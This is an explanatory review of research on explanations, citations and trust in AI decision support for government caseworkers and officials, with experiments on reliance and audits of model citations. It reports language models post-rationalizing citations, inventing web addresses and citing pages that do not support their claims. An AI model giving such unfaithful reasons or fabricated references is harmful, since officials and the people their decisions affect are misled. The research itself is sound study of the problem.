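# Explanations and sources in AI decision support for government and defence: when they help trust and decisions

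## What an explanation is, and how trust differs from good decisions

A decision support system is software that informs or recommends while a person formally makes the decision. Government caseworkers, police officers and military staff use such systems to summarise files, estimate risks and propose what to do next. Many of these systems display an explanation beside the output. An explanation here means any material that gives a reason for the output or a reason to believe it. It is meant to help people accept good output and catch bad output. Whether it does is an empirical question, which is easily confused with whether the explanation convinces people and whether it accurately describes how the system reached its output.

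A caseworker might have to decide an application for disability benefit with a 140-page file. The screen shows a half-page summary and a recommendation to refuse. Below that, it lists the factors and their weights: gap in medical records (0.41), part-time earnings (0.27) and length of residence (0.08). It then shows the sentence "The medical evidence does not cover the required twelve months", followed by a link to page 62 of the file, a letter from a hospital. The caseworker reads some or all of this, chooses "grant" or "refuse", and signs.

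The list of weights is a feature-based explanation. It shows which input factors most influenced a prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes one common way to compute such weights: delete or mask part of the input and measure how much the model's output changes. The line of prose is a written reason. In newer systems a language model writes it, often the same model that produced the answer. The link is a source-based explanation, which shows the documents, passages or data items presented as the basis for the output.

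Usage varies on whether a source counts as an explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) use "explanation" to mean the supporting detail in an answer and treat clickable sources separately, though they accept that a source could count as part of an explanation. The supporting detail gives reasons to think the answer is correct, and they don't assume that it also describes how the model reached that answer.

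Links like the one to page 62 usually come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model receives documents along with the question and writes its answer from them. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes its two components as a retriever, which searches a document store for relevant text, and a generator, normally a language model, which writes the answer. In a typical set-up, software first cuts the files into short passages. When a question comes in, the retriever ranks the passages by relevance to it and passes the top few to the model, with an instruction to answer only from those passages and to end each sentence with the number of the passage that supports it. The interface turns the numbers into links. The test system in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) gave the model five passages of roughly 100 tokens each, well under a page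 of text in total.

This procedure does not force the model to use the passages. The model can write a sentence from what it learned in training and still put a passage number at the end. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes systems in which the model writes the answer first and a search then finds documents that fit. Citations from such systems cannot reflect how the model produced the answer.

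### Convincing, faithful, useful

Plausibility is how convincing and understandable an explanation seems to a reader. Faithfulness is how far it reflects what produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept confusing the two. They gave the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. Suppose the explanation cites missed court dates, but the score came mostly from the defendant's address. The explanation is plausible because missed court dates are a reasonable concern, but it is unfaithful, and the judge may rely on it in a ruling. Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

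Users cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's workings by reading it more carefully. Anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. So when researchers ask users how good an explanation is, they are measuring its plausibility, however they word the question.

Written reasons from a language model raise a particular doubt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), a position paper whose first author also works at the Dutch police's AI lab, points out that a model generates its stated reason by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer. The reason may still be accurate, but its fluency is not evidence either way. Tests of whether such reasons are accurate have had mixed results.

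An explanation is useful if it helps a person decide better, which is separate from whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a thought experiment about a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. The system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon find the highlighted punctuation unconvincing, reject those answers, and perform better than they would have without the highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. A faithful explanation can also be useless, since it may consist of thousands of numerical weights that no caseworker could use.

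Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but they also propose treating a model's written reasons as arguments for the human to evaluate, without claiming that those reasons show how the model reached its answer. The two positions are easier to reconcile once it is clear what the caseworker wants to know. A caseworker checking whether the medical evidence covers twelve months can open page 62 and count, regardless of what happened inside the model. But finding out whether the system marks down applicants with part-time earnings requires a faithful explanation, and a good argument about the medical evidence doesn't help. Auditors and appeal tribunals will often be asking the second kind of question.

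### A page can back a sentence that came from somewhere else

The same distinction applies to citations. Citation support means that the cited source backs the statement attached to it. Citation faithfulness means that the source helped produce the statement. Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and given two documents, one about the capital and one about Berlin's night-life. The model answers "Berlin".

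- The model takes the answer from the document about the capital and cites it. The citation has support and is faithful.
- The model produces "Berlin" from its training, then cites the document about the capital because it agrees. The citation has support and is unfaithful.
- The model produces "Berlin" from its training, then cites the night-life document because the word "Berlin" occurs in it. The citation has neither.

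The first and second cases look identical on the screen. Wallat and colleagues call the behaviour in the second and third cases post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan estimate that it affects between 9 and 15 percent of cited sentences when a small open model answers Wikipedia-based questions.

There is a fourth combination, in which the model uses a source and gets it wrong. Say the hospital letter on page 62 reports treatment "since March 2024" and the model writes that treatment ended in March 2024. A search for text that supports the sentence would come back empty. A search for the text that caused it would lead straight to page 62 and expose the misreading. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, built a method for the causal search, which removes parts of the supplied text and measures how much less likely the model's sentence becomes. They use the terms "corroborative"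 for sources that support and "contributive" for sources that cause. (Wallat and colleagues reserve the phrase "faithful citation" for a source that does both, so they would not apply it to the misread letter.)

Support, unlike causation, does not depend on which model produced the output. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that if another model produced the same output, the same supporting sources would still apply. A caseworker, or anyone else with the file, can therefore check support. The time and effort needed to compare an output with its source is the verification cost. Support covers only what the output says, so a summary can have perfect support for every line and still leave out the specialist's report on page 97.

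### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that the system or its output is dependable. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. For example, in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had participants rate each answer from 1 to 10. Some definitions also include risk, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Reliance is what the person does with the output, usually measured by whether they follow it.

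Trust and reliance often move together. But Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust "neither necessary nor sufficient" for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. A caseworker with thirty files due by Friday may follow an AI summary despite distrusting it. A colleague may think highly of the summary and still read all 140 pages of the file, because a wrong refusal would be on their own record.

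What an agency should want is appropriate reliance: following the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured this with behavioural data, and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people manage it. (Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, many of them online crowd workers, which is worth remembering when the user in question is a trained officer.)

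A single yes/no question has four possible outcomes. In the table, p is the share of AI answers that are right, a is the rate at which users follow right answers, and b is the rate at which they follow wrong ones.

| | User follows | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct decision; share of all cases p·a | Wrong decision (underreliance); share p·(1−a) |
| **AI is wrong** | Wrong decision (overreliance); share (1−p)·b | Correct decision; share (1−p)·(1−b) |

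Automation bias is a tendency to defer to automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It makes people more likely to accept advice (left-hand column), which does harm when the advice is wrong (bottom left). Algorithm aversion is a tendency to reject automated advice that one would accept from a person. It makes people more likely to reject advice (right-hand column), which does harm when the advice is correct (top right).

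A count of cases in a cell does not prove that either tendency is at work. A caseworker who follows a wrong recommendation to refuse might have refused without it. To separate deference from coincidence, participants in most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review make their own decision first, then see the AI's answer and can change their minds. Schoeffer and colleagues object that real work seldom follows that order, and that people may stick to their first guess. Evidence of aversion must also include a comparison with the same advice from a human, since somebody who rejects good advice from any source is not averse to algorithms in particular.

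### From following to accuracy

The share of correct decisions, A, is the sum of the two cells in which the user ends up correct:

**A = p·a + (1−p)·(1−b)**

Schoeffer and colleagues use the same identity in other notation, where final accuracy is the sum of correct adherence and correct overriding. Trust is not a term in the identity. An explanation can affect accuracy only by changing a or b (or p, if producing the explanation alters the AI's answers).

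Suppose an agency's system gives recommendations in 100 cases and is right in 80, so its accuracy is p = 0.8. The agency then adds a written reason to each recommendation.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, from 1 to 7 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Cases in which users follow a right answer, out of 80 | 72 (a = 0.90) | 76 (a = 0.95) |
| Cases in which users follow a wrong answer, out of 20 | 6 (b = 0.30) | 14 (b = 0.70) |
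| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 72 + 14 = 86 | 76 + 6 = 82 |

Trust rises by almost a full point, but the number of correct decisions falls by 4. The reasons lead users to accept 4 right answers they would otherwise have rejected, but also 8 more wrong ones. If b had risen only to 0.50, the two effects would have cancelled out, and if it had risen less than that, the agency would have made more correct decisions than before. The trust ratings would have been the same in each case, so they can't be used to tell whether decisions improved.

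Accuracy alone can mislead too. Suppose users cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, so that a and b both equal some rate r. The formula then becomes A = (1−p) + (2p−1)·r, which rises with r whenever the AI is right more than half the time. With p = 0.8, an explanation that raises r from 0.6 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 56 to 74 percent, but only because users accept more of the AI's answers. They still do worse than the 80 percent they would get by accepting everything.

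It is also not enough for people to follow the system about as often as it is right. In an example by Schoeffer and colleagues, the AI is right in seven cases out of ten and the user follows it in exactly seven. The user's accuracy can be anything from 40 to 100 percent, depending on which seven. Luck can also distort the results of small trials. In this example, a user who picks the seven cases at random has an 18 percent chance of being more accurate than the AI. The AI also becomes harder to beat as it improves. When it is right 90 percent of the time, a person who follows fewer than 80 percent of its answers cannot do better than the AI alone, whichever answers they reject.

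The formula assumes the question has two possible answers, so that rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. With more options, a user who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one, and the second term shrinks to (1−p)·(1−b)·c, where c is the chance of finding it. For example, an officer who rightly rejects one of five proposed plans may then choose another bad one. The formula also counts all mistakes equally. A wrongful refusal of disability benefit and a wrongful grant each count as one incorrect decision, so an agency that thinks one is worse has to count them separately.

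## Experiments with AI answers that carry explanations, sources or both

To measure how often people follow right answers (a) and wrong ones (b), researchers need questions with known answers and an AI whose mistakes they control. In August 2024, Kim and colleagues ran such an experiment with 308 American adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI that the researchers introduced as a prototype similar to ChatGPT. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine.

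The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with three clickable links, which made eight kinds of answer. Every participant saw one of each kind, in random order and randomly paired with the questions. Theta was therefore wrong half the time, but participants did not know that, and they got no feedback as they went along.

One question was "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" The correct answer without an explanation or links was a single sentence saying no. The explanation added that Brazil has about 213 million of the continent's 440 million people, or roughly 48 percent. The links led to pages such as the CIA's World Factbook entry on Brazil. To get explanations for both right and wrong answers, the researchers gave ChatGPT the answer they wanted and asked why it was correct. The experiment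 can show whether such explanations convince people and help them decide, but not whether explanations faithfully reflect how a model reached its answer, because the researchers chose the answers.

The questions were unusually hard. The team wrote 32 from two children's books of surprising facts, tested them on 50 people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. The links were all real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is unusually good.

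### What people followed, and how sure they felt

| What came with the answer | Followed it when right (a) | Followed it when wrong (b) | Confidence when it was right (1–7) | Confidence when it was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

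"Followed" means that the participant's final answer matched Theta's. Nobody recorded participants' first guesses, so the figures include people who would have given that answer anyway. This probably explains why, in the first row, wrong answers shown alone were followed more often than right ones, since most people already believe the wrong answers to these questions.

An explanation made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong, by 11 percentage points for right answers and about 5 for wrong ones. Links to sources without an explanation led people to follow right answers 6 points more often and wrong answers 10 points less often. The 6-point rise is not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the effects on right and wrong answers is (p = 0.002), and appropriate reliance depends on that difference. When answers had both links and an explanation,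 most of the drop in following wrong answers disappeared. People followed 76.9 percent of wrong answers, compared with 78.2 percent when answers had neither.

Participants were more confident when the answer came with an explanation, links or both. They were rating their own final answer, so someone who opened a link and then rejected Theta's answer had good reason to feel sure. But most participants were not in that position. When Theta gave a wrong answer with links alone, participants' final answers were right 31.8 percent of the time, yet they rated their confidence at 5.43 out of 7. Participants were also less curious when a wrong answer came with both an explanation and links. In that case, 26 percent wrote down a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 65 percent after a wrong answer with neither.

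Kim and colleagues had found something similar in a smaller study of 16 people using the real ChatGPT on comparable questions. In a second round, participants could send follow-up prompts such as "Explain step by step". They submitted the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 of the 47 and fell in 8.

### From those rates to accuracy

The formula A = p·a + (1−p)·(1−b) uses these rates to calculate the share of correct decisions for an AI that is right more often than Theta. The table uses p = 0.5, as in the experiment, and p = 0.8.

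| What came with the answer | Correct decisions if the AI is right 50% of the time | Correct decisions if it is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| Explanation | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Sources | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Both | 51.5% | 68.5% |

Sources alone come out slightly ahead at 50 percent, and sources with an explanation come out ahead at 80 percent. Adding an explanation to the sources leads people to accept 6.5 points more of the right answers and 8.7 points more of the wrong ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many wrong answers there are. The two displays give equal accuracy when

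0.734p + 0.318(1−p) = 0.799p + 0.231(1−p),

which gives p = 0.087 / 0.152, or about 0.57. So sources alone beat sources plus an explanation only when the AI is right less than about 57 percent of the time. Few agencies would knowingly buy a system that bad.

By the same calculation, an explanation alone does better than sources alone once the AI is right more than about 75 percent of the time. Adding sources to an explanation helps however often the AI is right, because people given both an explanation and sources followed more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones than people given only an explanation.

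The 57 percent threshold is an illustration based on raw averages and is not suitable for a procurement rule. Each rate is based on 308 answers, so it has a margin of error of about five points either way. If the true gap for wrong answers were 4 points instead of 8.7, the threshold would fall to 38 percent. The calculation also holds a and b fixed while p changes, although people will probably learn to follow a system more if it is usually right. The researchers also chose the questions because people usually got them wrong, and the links they used were real and relevant. A system with poor links could produce quite different numbers.

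The choice of questions also explains why the figures in the right-hand column are so low. Even the best display reaches only 68.5 percent, compared with the 80 percent that people would get by accepting every answer. Participants rejected right answers about as often as wrong ones, so most of their rejections did harm. Officials who know their field should be better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and this might also change the ranking of the four displays.

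### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT wrote for Theta's wrong answers exposed the error by contradicting the answer. In one, ChatGPT stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. In another, it stated that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave the figures as 64 percent for skin and 83 percent for the lungs.

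People followed these self-contradicting answers 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for wrong answers with a consistent explanation. Without any explanation, the rate was about 73 percent. An explanation can therefore help a reader catch a mistake even without a source, if the mistake is visible in the text. This comparison is weaker than the main experiment because Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random. The contradictions appeared in three questions, which may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

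Even when the explanation underneath an answer showed that it was wrong, people went along with the answer 69.7 percent of the time. The explanations were short paragraphs that needed no special knowledge. A contradiction in a long summary of a case file would be much harder to spot, and a stronger language model than the 2024 version of ChatGPT would presumably leave fewer contradictions to find.

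### Whether people open the sources

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, 45 clicked on all four occasions when links were available, and the other 74 clicked on one to three of them. Participants opened at least one source for 26 percent of the answers that had any.

Users of commercial chatbots also engage little with references. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that hover and click rates for references were below 25 percent on every platform it covered. ChatGPT users engaged the most, with a hover rate of about 22 percent and a click rate of about 12 percent. Users were still satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

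*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports very different behaviour among 208 crowd workers from Prolific, who were asked to imagine that they released fact-checks to the public. Each person saw eight claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. For each claim, the screen showed a language model's verdict of true or false, its certainty score, and two boxes that opened the documents the model had used. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

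The researchers offer several reasons for the contrast with Kim's experiment. The evidence was one click away on the same page, the explanations quoted it and cited it by number, and participants may have felt that more was at stake in fact-checking than in ordinary question-answering. The experiment can't show which of these reasons mattered, but it does show that low click rates aren't inevitable.

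What the researchers did vary was the explanation, in three groups of about 70 people each:

- One group read an explanation of the verdict, which set out how the documents supported "true" or "false".
- One group read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which pointed to passages that agreed or conflicted and stated how each affected the certainty score.
- One group read a single sentence that repeated the verdict and the score.

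Participants then chose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research". Half the predictions were right.

| | Verdict and score only | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Used right ones and held back on wrong ones, share of all choices | 68.7% | 68.3% | 69.6% |
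| Confidence in own decision (1–7) | 5.78 | 5.70 | 5.78 |
| Helpfulness of explanations (1–5) | 3.32 | 3.88 | 3.80 |
| Participants who opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used the predictions, whether right or wrong, or how confident they were. The third row, which combines the two rates of use, barely changes. Yet people rated both kinds of explanation more helpful than the bare sentence. They also opened fewer documents when they had an explanation, using it in place of some of the reading.

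Warren and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that explanations need not mislead people who also have the evidence. That may be right, but every participant had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show whether having it made a difference. The null result is also weaker than it looks. People who read an explanation of the verdict used wrong predictions 4 points more often than people who read none, nearly the same gap as in Kim's experiment (4.6 points), but groups of 70 people are too small to distinguish a difference of that size from chance.

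The certainty score did change behaviour. Participants used 63 percent of the high-certainty predictions and only 47 percent of the low-certainty ones, even though the score did not indicate whether a prediction was right. The researchers had picked the eight claims so that high and low scores were equally common among right and wrong predictions. The verdict on the windmill claim, for example, was right but had a certainty of only 31 percent.

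These figures don't measure accuracy in the same sense as Kim's, because "do more research" is not a decision about the claim. Participants could choose it without consequence, whereas a caseworker who asked for more research on every file would soon be challenged. In the first trial sessions, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true or false, and people read the two documents, made up their minds and ignored the AI. The team then changed the question and added a five-minute limit so that people would consider the AI. People may hardly need the recommendation when the evidence is short enough to read in full.

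Sun, a co-author whose thesis reprints the final version of the paper, gives one more comparison. Participants used the AI's prediction 50 percent of the time when they reported basing a decision on the evidence, and 64 percent of the time when they did not. They also felt slightly more confident after using the evidence (5.82 against 5.62). The comparison shows that people who consulted the evidence were harder to persuade, but because it combines correct and incorrect predictions, it does not show whether they were any better at telling the two apart.

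### Trust in citations that nobody checks

Links may affect even people who do not open them. Ding and colleagues tested this by having 303 Prolific participants each ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 generated the answers, which were at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Each citation appeared only as a number in square brackets, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over it.

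About half of the participants who saw citations got relevant web addresses, which software found by running a web search on the finished answer and taking the top results. The rest got addresses picked at random from those for other participants' questions.

Answers without citations got an average rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. The increase from none to one was significant, but the increase from one to five was not.

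It is less clear whether irrelevant citations also raise trust. The paper's abstract states that trust rose "even when the citations were random", but the regression behind that claim gives weaker support. Citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but this gain was 0.27 points smaller when they were random, which leaves about 0.13 over no citations. Each of the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.09, so the true gain from random citations could easily be zero. The analysis also treats some 3,000 ratings as independent although they came from only 303 people, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

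The penalty for random citations is also strange. Participants checked fewer than one in ten cited answers (193 out of 1,976), and until they did, a random citation looked exactly like a relevant one. Those who never saw the addresses could not have trusted an answer less because its citations were irrelevant, so most of the 0.27 penalty is probably a chance difference between the groups. The experiment still provides useful evidence that bracketed citation numbers raise trust a little among people who mostly never check where they lead, but this is a narrower finding than the abstract suggests.

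Ding and colleagues found that people gave lower trust ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. This is a correlation, and the researchers favour the explanation that people checked because they were already suspicious. They start from the idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. They also found no significant fall in trust over the three answers after each check, even when the citation had turned out to be random and irrelevant.

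Warren and colleagues also found that participants who trusted the fact-checking system less relied more on the evidence (a correlation of −0.29). The paper reports a positive correlation between trust and use of the predictions across all participants (0.43), but a negative one within each of the three groups. These results cannot both be right, since the groups hardly differed in average trust or average use.

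Ding and colleagues did not record whether the chatbot's answers were correct, so nobody can tell whether the extra trust was deserved. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, address that issue more directly. They showed crowd workers two answers to the same question, one deliberately better than the other, and asked which they trusted more. The workers then chose again after seeing the same pair with explanations. Depending on the question, the explanation listed supporting passages, linked each statement to a passage, or described what the answer had left out.

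Workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. The increase is large, but the notes on the weaker answers were in effect warnings, such as one that the response "has no traceable origin". The researchers knew which answers were weak because they had made them so, whereas a working system usually lacks that information about its own output. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons.

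Łajewska and Balog report that listing sources helped most on factual questions and that people largely ignored sources on subjective ones. They base this on written comments, such as one worker's remark that "Sources are not needed for subjective questions". They deliberately favoured factual questions when testing sources, so they had no matched set of subjective questions to compare. They also say source lists had the strongest effect, but in their own counts statement-level links had slightly more switches from the worse answer to the better one (27, against 23 for source lists).

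Still, the distinction makes sense. A document can settle whether a hospital treated someone for twelve months, but many official decisions depend on judgements that documents cannot settle, such as whether an applicant's account is believable.

### A link as a tool and as a sign of credibility

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) generalizes from Kim's experiment that cues that make an answer easier to check work differently from cues that make it look more authoritative or complete. A link is both kinds of cue, because it lets readers check the answer if they open it, but only signals that somebody reputable stands behind the answer if they don't.

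If people use sources to check answers, sources should raise a and lower b in the accuracy formula, because a source agrees with right answers and conflicts with wrong ones. Sources that serve only as a sign of credibility should raise both, because they look the same on right and wrong answers. Kim and colleagues report accuracy separately for people who clicked on sources and people who did not, which allows a rough comparison.

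| | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No links available | 72.7% | 80.5% |
| Links available, none opened | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| Links available, at least one opened | 81.7% | 63.0% |

People who opened a link followed right answers about 19 percentage points more often than wrong ones, while people who opened none followed both at the same rate. The links may not account for the whole difference, because people chose whether to open them, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. They also spent twice as long on each question.

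After opening a source, people still followed 63 percent of the wrong answers, even though the sources were good. They may have skimmed, or opened a page that did not address the exact point. In the smaller study with the real ChatGPT, participants checked sources in 30 cases and still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer in 4 of them.

The middle row shows that participants followed slightly fewer wrong answers when links were present but unopened than when there were no links. Unopened links therefore did not appear to make people accept more mistakes, and the effect on ratings in Ding's experiment has no counterpart here in what people did. This may be a selection effect, since the people most inclined to believe Theta may not be the ones who skip links. Some participants may also have recognised a web address and thought again without clicking. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or broken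 links might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy, but all the links in their experiment worked.

The written comments show that some participants checked the sources, while others treated the presence of links as a sign of credibility. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with its sources. Twenty-nine wrote that they had rejected answers because there were no sources, and one called the lack of links "a red flag". Missing links did not indicate a wrong answer in this experiment, because the researchers had attached links to half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. Using links as a sign of credibility also depended on seeing answers both with and without them, and each participant saw four of each. An agency's tool would normally put links on every answer, so their presence could not distinguish better answers from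 worse ones.

People still look for signs of credibility when sources are not named. Warren and colleagues left out who had published each document and told participants to treat everything as reasonably reliable. Participants complained about this, and several gave more weight to evidence with statistics in it, apparently because they assumed that numbers come from reputable sources. But a chatbot can produce statistics as easily as citations, and real systems also attach links to statements that the linked page does not support.

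### From crowd workers to officials

All four experiments recruited members of the public online. Kim's participants spent just over a minute on each question and earned $3.75 for the session. Their wrong answers had no serious consequences, whereas mistakes in government decisions can lead to someone losing a benefit or going to prison.

This does not matter much for some purposes. Kim and colleagues assigned the displays at random, and the same people followed fewer wrong answers with links than without, so the links are the most likely cause. It is a reasonable first guess that links would also help other readers follow fewer wrong answers, whatever their job, if they do not know the answer and have good sources to hand.

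The sizes of the effects may not carry over to government work. In Kim's smaller study, with a researcher watching over a video call, participants checked the sources in 64 percent of the cases where ChatGPT gave any. The rate was 26 percent when participants worked online and unobserved. Participants in the smaller study had often asked for the sources themselves, which must have raised the rate. If a change of setting can more than double how often people check, a click rate measured on Prolific is a poor guide to how often staff in a police station would check. Officials put their names to decisions and may have to defend them on appeal, which should make them check more, but their caseloads should have the opposite effect. Data from crowd workers cannot show which pressure is stronger.

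Officials also use the same tool for months, whereas Kim's participants saw eight answers. The participants never learned which answers were wrong, so they could not find out that Theta failed half the time. A caseworker who keeps finding mistakes in a system's summaries will start to read them differently, and one who finds none for a year may stop opening the links.

Some of the workers in Łajewska and Balog's study wrote that they had relied on what they already knew, and a few dismissed the explanations for that reason. A specialist can reject a bad answer without opening a source, but can also overrule a good one out of overconfidence. Expertise also covers general knowledge better than it covers the facts of a file. A caseworker with twenty years of experience with disability claims still doesn't know what the hospital letter on page 62 says before reading it. On that point the caseworker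 knows no more than a crowd worker with a question about Brazil, and can either open the letter or trust the system.

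## Citations and stated reasons that do not show how the answer was produced

Opening a cited source helps only if the source exists and supports the sentence that cites it. In Kim's experiment, both were nearly always true because the researchers chose the links. Working systems don't guarantee either. Several groups have measured how often language models' citations fail these conditions by checking each one against its source, without involving users.

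### Whether the cited page exists and supports the sentence

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses cited by ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight were language models with web search, and two were "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. A program tried each address and, if no page loaded, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. The researchers took an archived copy to mean that a real page had gone offline, and no copy to mean that the page had probably never existed.

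Between 5 and 18 percent of the cited web addresses failed to load, depending on the system, and between 3 and 13 percent had probably never existed. The paper calls its estimates of invented addresses lower bounds, which is doubtful because a real page that nobody archived also counts as invented. The paper also found that deep research agents invented a larger share of their addresses than search models did (10.7 percent against 4.8). That difference mostly reflects one product, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, which supplied 73 percent of the agents' addresses and had the highest rate of any system at 13.3 percent. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5 percent.

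Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a web address loads, and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10 to 20 percent of addresses, often because websites block automated visits. A system that answers only from an agency's files should do even better, since software can reject any citation number that matches no passage.

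A citation can point to a real paper that does not support the claim. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, audited 4,863 citations that three open-weight models (models anyone can download) produced while researching unsolved biomedical questions. The models invented only 0.7 percent of the references, but 15.9 percent of the real ones did not support the claim. One model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91 percent effective, which is roughly right, but cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

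The 15.9 percent figure comes from a language model that assessed the citations mostly from titles and abstracts. A different model assessed the same citations and put the rate at 10.6 percent. The first model also rated 46.7 percent of the citations as only partly supporting their claims, and counting those as failures raises its rate to about 63 percent. The audit is therefore much stronger evidence that wrong references outnumber invented ones than it is for any particular rate of wrong references.

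In *Cited but Not Verified*, a study from the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models as research agents on the open web. Here too, a language model judged whether each cited page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. The table shows seven of the 14 models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
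|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open-weight) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The scoring was harsh, so the right-hand column probably overstates the problem. The researchers applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even though it may not have been meant to cover them. The judge also had to mark a fact as unsupported when uncertain. The reported sample was 130 questions, but success rates such as 16.7 and 93.3 percent are impossible with 130 and fit 30 exactly, so the sample may have been much smaller. Even so, the gap between the columns is too wide for the scoring choices to explain easily. A link to a page on the right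 subject is therefore weak evidence that the sentence citing it is true.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and stayed on topic throughout. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. Longer reports may also contain more uncited sentences that the scoring rule includes, which would exaggerate the fall.

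Some of the highest figures for unsupported claims count whole answers instead of single statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 audit by Wu and colleagues, in which 50 to 90 percent of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support. These figures are compatible because an answer usually contains several statements. If an answer has five, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of lacking support, the chance that all five are supported is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so about 83 percent of such answers would not be fully supported. The whole-answer figure matters more to a caseworker who relies on an entire summary, since a single wrong line can lead to a wrong refusal.

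### Citing a document the model did not need

These audits measure whether a cited document supports the claim. A citation can pass such an audit and still be unfaithful, for example when a model answers "Berlin" from its training and then cites a document that agrees.

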